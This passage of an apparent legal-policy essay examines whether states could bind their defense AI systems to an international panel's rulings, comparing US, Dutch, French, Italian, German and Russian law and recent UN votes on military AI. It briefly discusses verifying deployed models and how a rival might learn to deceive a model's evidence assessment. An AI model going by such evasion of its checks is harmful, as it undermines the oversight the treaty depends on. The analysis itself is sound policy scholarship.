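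If the Senate attached the same eight words to the example treaty, a President who lost the vote on the port strike could determine that the strike was a domestic matter, and the ruling version would have no more force than the advice version. Every other party could use the same wording against the United States.

*Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained*, a comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, disputes a suggestion that the Connally reservation would probably protect the United States if another country challenged its use of irritant and anti-plant chemicals in war. The comment's position is sensible, since a war abroad is hardly a domestic matter. But when a clause lets a government decide what is domestic, a judge may be unable to overrule that decision, even if the government calls a missile strike domestic. Negotiators who want a panel to rule on such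 claims would have to let it decide the limits of its own jurisdiction.

### A recommendation from the General Assembly

The General Assembly might recommend that every state build its defense AI to respect the panel's rulings. Article 11 of the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly consider the principles governing disarmament and make recommendations about them, so the drafters did not consider arms too domestic to discuss. In December 2023, the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons that asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views.

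No state has to follow such a recommendation, so the United States could change nothing in response. The Pentagon would therefore gain no freedom if Article 2(7) stopped the Assembly from making one.

### A ruling under a treaty the state has joined

A ruling by the example panel would bind the United States because it had agreed to be bound when it joined. The *Wimbledon* judgment answers the claim that the United States could not agree to this, and the Nationality Decrees opinion answers the claim that the matter is still purely domestic. The parties could instead give the panel's job to the ICJ. An opponent could at least cite Article 2(7) against the ICJ, since it is a UN organ, but the court decides disputes between states only if they have consented.

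Consent covers only what the state agreed to. If the panel ruled on whether an American AI could help the National Guard control a riot in Chicago, it would exceed its powers, and the United States could rightly refuse to comply.

The objection is fully justified if the United States never joins. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them, and the ICJ's paragraph on armaments leads to the same result. If forty other countries created the panel and announced that its rulings bind every defense AI in the world, the announcement would have no legal effect on the United States until the President and the Senate chose to join, which makes this a statutory obstacle.

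### An order from the Security Council

The Security Council can sometimes bind a state that never agreed to the limit in question. If a country's defense AI had helped it attack two neighbors, the Council could find a threat to the peace and order the country to install the panel's limits. Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and a threat to international peace is hardly a domestic matter anyway. The country also gave a more general consent when it joined the United Nations, because members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, that duty prevails over their obligations under other treaties.

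The Council has given such orders about weapons. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, it ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. Although the Council had the legal authority to give this order, North Korea's ambassador rejected the resolution and walked out, and his government went on to build more nuclear weapons.

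The United States could veto any Security Council enforcement order about its own AI or an ally's. Article 27 of the Charter lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each veto any Council decision that is not procedural. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII.

For the five permanent members, this obstacle is political. Any of them could vote for limits on its own AI or abstain, and the ICJ accepted in 1971 that an abstention does not count as a veto. The other 188 UN members have no such choice once the Council has voted. A member that objected to an order to limit its AI would have a weak case on sovereignty, since it had accepted the Charter, but a better one on fairness, because five governments can impose limits on its AI that they can refuse for their own.

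## How other constitutions treat the same question

The American objections don't appear in every constitution, so they don't come from sovereignty itself, which every state has. Some constitutions expressly let the state give power to international bodies, and several forbid aggressive war. The ruling version of the example treaty, in which the AI refuses because the panel has ruled, would meet little legal resistance in the Netherlands and rather more in Germany. In Russia, the outcome would depend on a court that the President can influence.

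### The Netherlands

Article 90 of the Dutch constitution requires the government to promote the international legal order. Article 92 allows a treaty to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on international institutions. If a treaty conflicts with the constitution, parliament can still approve it under Article 91 if two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber are in favor. Article 120 forbids the courts to review whether the treaty is constitutional.

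Two-thirds of the US Senate cannot cure a treaty's conflict with the Bill of Rights, but a Dutch supermajority can approve the conflict itself.

If the Dutch defense AI refused to help with the port strike, an opponent of the treaty would cite Article 97 of the constitution, which gives the government supreme authority over the armed forces. It is debatable whether a veto over one system takes away any of that authority, but parliament could avoid settling the point by approving the treaty with a two-thirds majority, as it did in 2001 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

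A panel ruling might override Dutch legislation. Under Articles 93 and 94, as translated in ITCILO's *Constitution of the Netherlands*, decisions of international bodies become binding once published if their scope "may encompass everyone", and conflicting laws do not apply. A ruling on one missile strike is addressed to one government, so a Dutch court could decide that these articles don't cover it. That would matter little, because the government owns the AI and can comply without a court order. Parliament would still be wise to write the duty to comply into the act approving the treaty.

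Dutch judges apply international rules to military matters, within limits. In February 2024 an appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the responsible minister should assess the exports, gave the government six weeks to reconsider the export license, and kept the ban in place meanwhile. A minister who had to obey the panel would have less discretion than the Supreme Court left to this one.

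The remaining legal obstacle in the Netherlands is therefore parliamentary approval of the treaty by statute, perhaps with a two-thirds majority. Parliament would not have to amend the constitution. Article 91 sets no express limit on what such a majority may approve, so even the lock might be lawful there.

### France and the International Criminal Court

France needed a constitutional amendment to join the same criminal court. On December 24, 1998, its President and Prime Minister asked the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review treaties before ratification, whether the ICC's statute was compatible with the constitution. Its decision, *98-408 DC* (1999), began with a clause from 1946 under which France accepts, "subject to reciprocity", the limits on its sovereignty that peace requires. France could therefore join a permanent international court in principle, but the Conseil found three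 conflicts between specific provisions of the statute and the constitution.

The statute gave no effect to the constitution's special protections for the President, ministers and members of parliament. It could also oblige France to hand over someone whom a French amnesty or time limit protected from prosecution. It let the ICC's prosecutor interview witnesses and examine public places in France without French authorities present. The Conseil held that the last two features violated the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty".

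The example panel puts nobody on trial, so the first two conflicts would not arise. The third might, if the treaty let foreign inspectors examine an AI model in a French data center without a French official present. Negotiators could avoid that conflict by having an official accompany the inspectors. A veto over a military operation is harder to assess, because the ICC decision did not concern one. The Conseil could well find that deciding when to use force is an essential condition of sovereignty.

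The Conseil might also apply the reciprocity condition more strictly than it did for the ICC, where it waived the condition because states must help punish the gravest crimes whether or not others do. Under the example treaty, each party accepts limits in exchange for the others doing the same, so France would have a better argument that its AI need only comply while the other parties' AI does too.

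France amended its constitution on July 8, 1999, less than six months after the decision, adding a one-sentence Article 53-2 that allows the Republic to recognize the ICC's jurisdiction. Congress proposed the most recent amendment to the US Constitution in 1789, and it took effect in 1992. A constitutional bar can therefore be easy to remove in one country and close to permanent in another. France also learned of the conflict before ratifying. American federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so the United States would probably have to join the example treaty before finding out whether it was constitutional.

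### Italy's exception for fundamental rights

Under Article 11 of its constitution, Italy rejects war "as an instrument of aggression" and as a way to settle international disputes. It also accepts limits on its sovereignty, on equal terms with other states, for the sake of peace and justice among nations. This seems to favor joining the example treaty, but Italy's Constitutional Court has refused to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

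In February 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts had to dismiss claims against Germany by victims of Nazi war crimes, because one state is immune from such claims in another's courts. *Constitutionalising the International Legal Order through Case Law* describes how Italy complied at first. Parliament quickly passed a law to give full effect to the judgment, and the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, accepted Germany's immunity. Then a court in Florence, hearing claims by three Italians whom German forces had deported for forced labor, asked the Constitutional Court whether the constitution allowed such immunity.

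The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No. 238 Year 2014* (2014) accepted that Italian judges could not review the ICJ's interpretation of international law, but held that this interpretation left the victims with no court to hear them, violating the constitution's guarantees of human rights and access to justice. The court calls such principles "counter-limits", meaning limits on the entry of outside law that even Article 11 does not remove.

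The Italian Constitutional Court struck down the 1957 statute that had brought the UN Charter into Italian law, but only to the extent that the statute required obedience to this one ICJ judgment. The court called Italy's commitment to obey other ICJ judgments "unchanged" and said that this duty has effect in Italian law through the 1957 statute. In *Medellín*, nobody could name a country that treats ICJ judgments as binding domestic law. Although the Italian decision is best known for defying the ICJ, it brings Italy close to being such a country.

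The 2014 decision is a weak precedent against the example treaty, because a panel ruling against a missile strike does not deny anyone access to a court. An Italian opponent would need to rely on another right, such as the right to life of people whom the AI failed to defend, and the treaty's exception for an attack in progress largely answers that objection. If the Constitutional Court did find a conflict with a supreme principle, only a change in the judges' views could resolve it, because the court holds that parliament cannot alter these principles even by constitutional amendment.

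*On human dignity and State sovereignty* reports that Italian courts ordered Germany to pay damages in 2015. Germany sued Italy at the ICJ again in April 2022. Italy then created its own fund to compensate the victims and ended enforcement against German property. Its Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement in 2023.

### Germany

Germany's Basic Law, its constitution, dates from 1949 and offers several ways to join the example treaty. In the English text on Legislationline, Article 24(1) lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to international organizations by an ordinary law. Article 24(2) lets it enter a "system of mutual collective security" and accept limits on its sovereignty for the sake of peace. Article 24(3) requires Germany to join agreements for general, comprehensive and compulsory arbitration between states. The panel would judge only one kind of dispute, so that duty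 probably doesn't cover it, but the drafters clearly thought a state could accept compulsory outside judgment and still be a state. *Law amending the Basic Law (Articles 109, 115 and 143h)* (2025) loosened borrowing limits for defense and did not change Article 24.

The most useful precedent is a July 1994 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about German forces in Bosnia and Somalia. *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the official summary. The court held that under Article 24(2) of the German constitution, Germany may declare itself "bound by decisions of an international organization" without transferring any sovereign power to it. American lawyers, by contrast, still argue over whether a promise to obey an outside body gives away power.

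The objection to foreign command is also easier to answer in Germany, because the same decision allows an outside body much more power than the panel would need. Once the legislature has approved membership in a collective security system, German soldiers may serve in operations under that system's military command, if its founding treaty provided for this.

The example treaty would arguably count as such a system. The 1994 test requires rules for keeping the peace, an organization, and mutual obligations that give each member security. The treaty has the first two and obliges its members not to attack. It does not oblige them to defend a victim, but the court thought it irrelevant whether a system mainly guarantees peace among its members or mainly organizes help against outsiders. If judges still found that the treaty did not qualify, the government could use Article 24(1) to transfer a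 limited power to the panel by law.

Germany's rules on parliament's role are stricter. The 1994 decision requires the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, to approve any deployment of armed forces, in principle beforehand. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) enforced this rule after German soldiers flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey from February 26 to April 17, 2003, around the time of the Iraq invasion. The government had called the flights routine and had not sought approval. The court ruled that it should have done so, and described the German military as a "parliamentary army".

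In an emergency the government may act first, but it must seek the Bundestag's approval without delay and recall the forces if the Bundestag asks. The Bundestag can approve or reject a deployment, but it cannot order one that the government doesn't want. The panel's veto would fit this system fairly easily, because it adds another body that can say no. A favorable ruling from the panel could not replace the Bundestag's vote. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, left the approval requirement in force, as a summary in the Bundestag's archive confirms.

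The 2009 judgment also limits how much authority Germany can transfer. The court noted that the Lisbon Treaty exempts military decisions from its procedures for switching to majority voting, and stressed that any member may leave the union even against the others' wishes. It also reserved the power to check whether European institutions had exceeded the authority Germany gave them. In May 2020 it used that power against the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about bond purchases by the European Central Bank. If the example panel began ruling on German arms exports, the German court would probably decide that those rulings had no effect in Germany.

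Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats the right to leave as a sign that membership depends on Germany's continuing will. The lock would be hard to defend under this reasoning, because Germany could leave the treaty without regaining control of its AI. Amending the Basic Law might not help either, since Article 79(3) protects its core democratic principles from amendment. The lock may therefore face an even higher constitutional bar in Germany than in the United States.

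The ruling version mainly needs a statute. The Bundestag could later repeal that statute, because the Federal Constitutional Court held in December 2015 that a newer statute may override an ordinary treaty in German law. But the general rules of international law, including the customary ban on aggression, rank above statutes under Article 25. A Bundestag majority could therefore escape the panel without gaining any right to attack another country.

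Germany also faces a political obstacle. When it accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction in 2008, it excluded disputes connected with deploying its armed forces abroad. The government did this because it did not want foreign judges deciding such cases, not because the Basic Law required it. The example treaty would require Germany to let foreign judges decide them.

### Other parliaments that vote on deployments

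Few countries are as strict as Germany about parliamentary approval for military missions abroad. Since 2008 the French government has had to inform parliament within three days of starting a military intervention abroad, but it needs parliament's approval only to continue beyond four months. The Dutch government must normally inform parliament before sending forces to uphold the international legal order. Under a 2016 law, Italian missions abroad need parliament's authorization. In Britain, a vote before military action is only a political custom. The House of Commons rejected military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272 in August 2013, but Prime Minister Theresa May joined strikes there in April 2018 without first seeking its approval.

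These rules suggest an alternative to the panel, in which a state builds its AI so that it helps with an attack only if parliament has already voted for the attack. This would avoid any foreign control. The delay and publicity of a vote might reassure a rival somewhat, but in a parliamentary system the government usually has a majority in parliament.

### Constitutions that forbid aggressive war

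Article 26 of the German Basic Law makes it unconstitutional to act with intent to disturb peaceful relations between nations, "especially to prepare for a war of aggression", and requires the state to criminalize such acts. Italy bans wars of aggression in Article 11 of its constitution. France promised in 1946 never to fight a war of conquest, South Korea's constitution renounces aggressive wars, and Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war altogether.

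In these countries, opponents of the example treaty cannot object that the panel would take away the government's power to attack its neighbors, because the constitution already bans such attacks. The panel would help enforce domestic law. The US Constitution has no such ban, so American supporters of the treaty cannot make this argument.

Domestic courts have often left these bans unenforced. After NATO bombed Belgrade's television station in 1999, relatives of the dead sued Italy, and in 2002 the Court of Cassation held that judges could not review acts of war. South Korea's Constitutional Court declined in 2004 to review the decision to send troops to Iraq. In 2006 German federal prosecutors refused to investigate their government's role in the Iraq war, partly because the criminal law then in force punished preparing an aggressive war but not waging one. Germany has since closed that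 gap. Costa Rica is one exception. It has no army but had declared support for the Iraq invasion, and its constitutional judges annulled that support in 2004.

A German case about military software is closer to the example treaty. In April 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a software project for the armed forces because he feared it would support the Iraq war. A military court demoted him. In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him. It held that the constitution protected his freedom of conscience, and it expressed serious doubts about the war's legality. Captain Huet-Vaughn, the American doctor who refused to deploy to the Gulf in 1991, did not get that protection. Pfaff's case shows that a democracy can let a subordinate refuse military work over a war's legality without losing control of its army, although conscience cannot justify an AI's refusal.

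German judges still give the government considerable room to interpret international law. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis who wanted Germany to do more about American drone strikes that relied on the Ramstein air base. The court accepted that Germany may sometimes have to protect people abroad from systematic violations of international law, but it deferred to the government's legal assessment as long as that assessment was defensible. The example panel would remove that deference in the cases it decides.

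The panel's standard would not match these constitutional bans exactly. Article 26 of the Basic Law covers acts intended to disturb the peace, while Article 2(4) of the UN Charter can also cover a strike that a government sincerely but wrongly considers self-defense. If a German government ordered the port strike on bad intelligence, the panel could find it unlawful even though nobody had violated Article 26. The panel would then be adding a restriction through the treaty, which supporters would have to defend under Article 24.

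### Russia

Parts of Russia's constitution seem more favorable to treaties than America's. Under Article 15, in the translation the Venice Commission published as *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* (2021), a treaty prevails over a conflicting statute. Article 79 allows Russia to transfer some of its powers to interstate associations. But since 2020, Article 79 has also provided that decisions of international bodies "shall not be executed" if they rest on a reading of a treaty that contradicts the constitution. Under Article 125, Russia's Constitutional Court decides whether they do.

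The court had already claimed this power. In January 2017 it ruled that Russia did not have to pay about €1.9 billion that the European Court of Human Rights had awarded to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, objected to the 2020 wording. The American Society of International Law reports that the commission was concerned that "contrary to the Constitution" was too broad, since the older text mentioned only individual rights and the fundamentals of the constitutional system.

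Italy's Constitutional Court also refuses to give effect to some international judgments, but only when they conflict with a short list of supreme principles, and in 2014 it did so against its government's wishes. Russia's rule covers a conflict with any part of the constitution. Under Article 83 of the Russian constitution, the President can ask the upper house of parliament to remove Constitutional Court judges for conduct that tarnishes their office. The President is also commander in chief under Article 87, so a judge who told him to obey the panel would risk removal.

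If Russia joined the ruling version and then ordered its AI to help attack the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, the panel would presumably find the attack unlawful. But in October 2022 Russia amended its constitution to list four Ukrainian regions as its own, including the Zaporizhzhia region, although Ukraine still held the city. The Russian court could hold that the panel's ruling contradicted the constitution by treating a region listed there as foreign. An AI trained to follow Russian law would then help with the attack.

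Parliamentary approval would add little protection. Article 102 of Russia's constitution lets the upper house decide whether Russian forces can be used abroad, and it unanimously consented on February 22, 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian criminal law also forbids planning or waging an aggressive war. On March 16, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and Russia rejected the order.

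The obstacle in Russia is thus constitutional, since the treaty could not guarantee that any particular ruling would take effect. But parliament can amend Article 79 by supermajority with the approval of two-thirds of the regional legislatures, without the special constitutional assembly that some other provisions require. President Putin proposed the 2020 amendments in January and they took effect in July, so a Russian government that wanted to obey the panel could probably remove the bar within months.

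## Objections that are political

Even if lawyers had settled every question so far in the treaty's favor, the President could decline to sign it, and 34 senators could vote it down for any reason. Their objections would be political, since they could lawfully agree to the treaty, but may still be good. A senator who fears that the panel would get Americans killed has a serious reason to vote no, and a constitutional amendment would not change that vote.

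### Judges whom no voter can remove

The US government recently bluntly attacked the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses, as an unaccountable foreign court. On October 9, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned Americans about "globalist experts that are an ocean away" who wanted more power at the expense of American sovereignty (Christenson, 2026, *Rubio slaps fresh sanctions on ‘rogue’ International Criminal Court*). A State Department memo from the same week accused the court of seeking to become "the unaccountable global arbiter" (Christenson, 2026, *US slapping fresh sanctions on ‘unaccountable’ International Criminal Court*).

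The complaint is stronger against the example panel, because the panel's mistakes could kill more people. Suppose the panel forbids the port strike, and a year later missiles from that port kill thousands of people in San Diego. Voters would have no way to hold the three jurists accountable, though they could vote out the President, who had wanted to prevent the attack.

Supporters can answer that voters would have consented through the President and senators they elected. Rubio's argument leaves room for this reply. When he announced sanctions on the ICC's president in August, he accused the targets of pursuing officials whose government "has not consented to ICC jurisdiction" (quoted in Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). The State Department memo likewise objected to the court's power over "those who did not accept its authority". That objection would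 not apply to a panel the United States had joined by treaty, though the panel would still be overseas.

Another reply is that accountability to American voters does nothing for the people who live near the port. They don't vote in American elections, and Americans might well approve of the strike. A Center for International Policy article on the Venezuela operation cites the maxim that "no one is judge in his own case" and argues that a state cannot settle the legality of its own conduct. This is persuasive about who should judge an attack, but less so about who should bear the consequences when the judges are wrong, since the panel's members would bear none of them.

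### Rivals that may not bind themselves

A careful opponent would also object that a rival's AI might attack when the American AI refuses to. The rival might stay out of the treaty, or join and cheat. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons program for years, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States had given up its own program in 1969. The convention had no inspectors. A government could hide a second AI model more easily than an anthrax factory.

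Governments that accept outside judges often worry about being bound while their rivals are not. Since February 2017, Britain has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons from its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction unless the other four nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part in the case. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to accept them while their adversaries stay free. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed a non-binding list of principles, and the United States and China declined.

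Negotiators can meet part of this objection by providing that the treaty takes effect only once named rivals have joined, but then it may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, several other listed countries have not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

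The treaty could also end America's obligation if a rival broke its own. International law already lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party. With AI, engineers could automate the response, so that each side's AI stayed within its limits only while the other side's AI passed regular checks. *Treaty-Following AI* presents such limits as a reciprocal commitment that states make before either has a reason to cheat. But automatic release would be dangerous, because a broken network link during a crisis could free both AIs to help with attacks when each government most feared the other. The treaty should therefore require a delay and a public accusation before the limits are lifted.

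Even a one-sided commitment would limit the United States less than the objection implies. The American AI could still help repel an attack. The United States would lose the ability to use it for a first strike that the panel considered unlawful, and that ability is what the rival fears.

### What inspectors might learn

Nobody would trust the arrangement without a way to check that each state's AI contained the limit. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a "security-transparency tradeoff" that has weakened past arms control agreements, because checking compliance can reveal secrets. In the 1990s, Iraq accused United Nations weapons inspectors of spying for Washington, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi communications.

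Governments have more to hide about an AI system than about most weapons. Anyone who copied the model would have the weapon itself, unlike someone who photographed a missile. A rival that learned how the model evaluates evidence might also learn to deceive it, for example by moving launchers in a pattern that the model classifies as a routine exercise. A defense ministry would therefore have reasons to refuse to show foreigners its best system even if it were not planning aggression.

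A limit built into the AI should make inspections less intrusive, since inspectors would not have to monitor every order a commander gives. But someone would still have to examine the model before deployment and confirm later that the military was using the same one.

The Cold War provides a partial precedent for the later check. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. They checked what left the plants without touring the production lines. A digital fingerprint could similarly show that a deployed AI model matches an approved one without revealing the model's contents. The first examination remains the hard part, but two governments that both accepted its risks could lawfully allow it now.

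### A mistaken veto

The military objection is that an honest panel, working from incomplete evidence, could forbid a strike that a country needs to survive. On June 5, 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and it won the war in six days. Lawyers still argue whether the attack was self-defense. A panel that applied Daniel Webster's strict test might have voted against it.

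Six years later, on October 6, 1973, Israeli intelligence concluded that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if Israel had started the war. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the fighting that followed.

Opponents of the treaty can cite 1973 as an example of the harm restraint can do. Supporters can reply that the United States did help, with a huge airlift of weapons, and that Israel survived. It is hard to know what a first strike would have changed. The important difference is that Meir was free to judge the risk for her own country, even if she judged it wrongly, whereas under the treaty's ruling version the panel would make that judgment.

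Wrongly allowing AI to assist in a war can also do harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. If a panel had barred American AI from helping, and its ruling had prevented the war, many lives would have been spared. Anyone counting the wars a country might lose because of a bad veto should also count the wars a good veto might prevent, though nobody can reliably estimate either number.

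The risk from a mistaken veto also varies by country. A small state that one surprise attack could destroy has more to fear than the United States, whose missile submarines would survive almost any first strike. American planners would still worry about a war over Taiwan, where the side that struck airfields and ships first could gain a large advantage. The exception for attacks in progress would let the AI help once missiles had been launched, but the airfields might already be destroyed by then.

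Treaties often address such fears by including a right to withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and North Korea invoked that clause in January 2003. A similar clause would reassure senators that no panel could bind the United States permanently, but it would reassure the rival less. Three months' notice would also be too long if the missiles at the port will be ready in one month.

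### Three earlier refusals

In three well-known comparable cases, the law did not stop governments from accepting outside control of their forces or outside judgment of how they used those forces.

The UN Charter required members to negotiate agreements under Article 43 "as soon as possible", so that the Security Council would have forces to call on. The military chiefs of the five permanent members drafted general principles and reported in April 1947 that they agreed on 25 of 41 articles. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equal forces of every kind. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, with one country supplying more ships and another more troops. The five also disagreed about where to base the forces and how soon the forces would go home. The talks stalled permanently in 1948.

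The plan for UN forces failed because the Soviet Union and the United States did not trust each other's troops abroad. It failed even though all five permanent members had ratified the Charter, the UN Participation Act let the President negotiate for the United States, and each permanent member could have vetoed any use of the forces. That is discouraging for the example treaty, under which the United States would have no veto.

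The European Defence Community came closer to success. France proposed it in 1950 to rearm West Germany without creating a separate German army. In May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to merge much of their armed forces under common institutions. Governments dealt with constitutional doubts about the treaty. The Netherlands revised its constitution in 1953 to allow transfers of power to international bodies, and West Germany amended its Basic Law in March 1954 to declare the treaty compatible with it.

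On August 30, 1954, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop the European Defence Community treaty without a full debate. Many deputies feared a revived German army, and many hated the idea of giving up the French one. Some opponents also called the treaty unconstitutional, but their votes were what defeated it. Four months later the same Assembly agreed to let West Germany rearm within NATO, with an international agency checking that it kept its promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The deputies had refused a common army but accepted outside inspection of weapons, which suggests that political opposition can depend heavily on the terms.

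The third refusal came from the United States. On April 6, 1984, with a lawsuit from Nicaragua imminent, Secretary of State George Shultz told the United Nations that the United States no longer accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American countries, effective immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later. In its 1946 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, the United States had promised six months' notice before any termination, and in November 1984 the court held it to that promise. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985 and gave notice in October that it was ending the declaration altogether.

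The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, explained the decision to senators that December. He said fewer than a third of the world's states had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and a majority of UN members, who help elect its judges, often opposed the United States on important questions. These complaints were about reciprocity and accountability, not a constitutional bar. The Senate had consented to the declaration in 1946, and President Reagan ended it without asking the Senate again.

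The episode also shows that a notice period can keep a case alive until judgment but cannot make a determined government obey the result. The United States could not escape the lawsuit with a letter sent three days before it was filed.

### How a refusal became law

American opposition to the International Criminal Court began as a political choice, and Congress later wrote part of it into law. President Clinton signed the court's founding treaty on December 31, 2000, but did not send it to the Senate. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join. Under the law at that time, a later President who disagreed could have asked the Senate for its consent and cooperated with the court in the meantime, though a 1999 law barred funding for it.

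That August, Congress passed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act. It bars American courts and government agencies, including state and local ones, from many kinds of cooperation with the ICC, and it authorizes the President to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans the court detains. Congress has since loosened the law, most recently in 2022 to allow help with investigations in Ukraine. But a President who wants full cooperation still has to persuade Congress to repeal the remaining restrictions.

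Sanctions are easier to undo than the 2002 act because a President can lift them alone. President Trump first authorized them against ICC officials in June 2020, and President Biden revoked that order in April 2021. Trump issued a new order, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (The White House, 2025), under a law that gives Presidents emergency economic powers. On October 9, 2026, the Treasury extended the sanctions to the whole court. It allowed transactions needed to keep the court running to continue for 180 days, which the State Department said would give member countries time to address American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

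Courts may limit the sanctions first. In July 2026, rights groups sued on First Amendment grounds (Hurowitz, 2026, *Trump's Sanctions Against the ICC Are Unconstitutional, Rights Groups Say*). Three ICC judges are also challenging the sanctions against them and the underlying order (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). If all these challenges succeeded, the United States would have to stop punishing people who work with the ICC, but it would be no closer to joining.

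Part of this dispute would not arise under the example treaty. The ICC claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory regardless of the suspect's nationality, so it can pursue Americans even though the United States never joined. The example panel would not have that kind of jurisdiction, and the 2002 act, which names the ICC, would not prevent the United States from joining the treaty.

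The sanctions do expose a practical weakness, however. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that they cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, although the Treasury has licensed some information technology services. An angry President could easily use similar sanctions to cripple a panel that certified AI models on American cloud servers. If the AI needed the panel's approval to keep working, the sanctions could also disable the President's own system, so negotiators would have to decide in advance what the AI does when the panel stops responding.

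Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued a joint statement disagreeing with the American sanctions and promising to keep supporting the court. Several of them would be natural early members of the example treaty, but without the United States, China or Russia, the treaty would leave out the militaries that other countries have most reason to fear.

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

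The United States now rejects international control of civilian as well as military AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. On November 6 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which passed it by 166 votes to 5. The resolution mainly encouraged governments to discuss the dangers and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American complaint that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

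In 2024 the United States had voted for a similar resolution. Its position changed under a different President while the Constitution stayed the same. The change is a clear example of a political obstacle, and it shows that such obstacles can appear or disappear with an election.

The United States and Russia also opposed a second resolution that day, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Yet the Trump administration is evidently more willing to use AI to check other countries' compliance with arms control agreements than to let those countries restrict American AI. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

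China's position is less clear. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China urged countries, especially the major powers, to use military AI prudently and responsibly. It was not among the five countries that voted against the military AI resolution that month. But it has shown little willingness to let outsiders judge its own forces. In 2006 it excluded disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. When an arbitral tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines in the South China Sea dispute in 2016, China called the decision null and void.

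Most countries want rules on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on them by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on December 1 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

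On October 29, 2026, the committee went further and called for negotiations, by 163 votes to 5. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no, and that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

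Those negotiations were supposed to take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

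*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority kept weakening its text to win over the two countries. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol became one for "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but, as the Associated Press noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), did not commit to binding rules.

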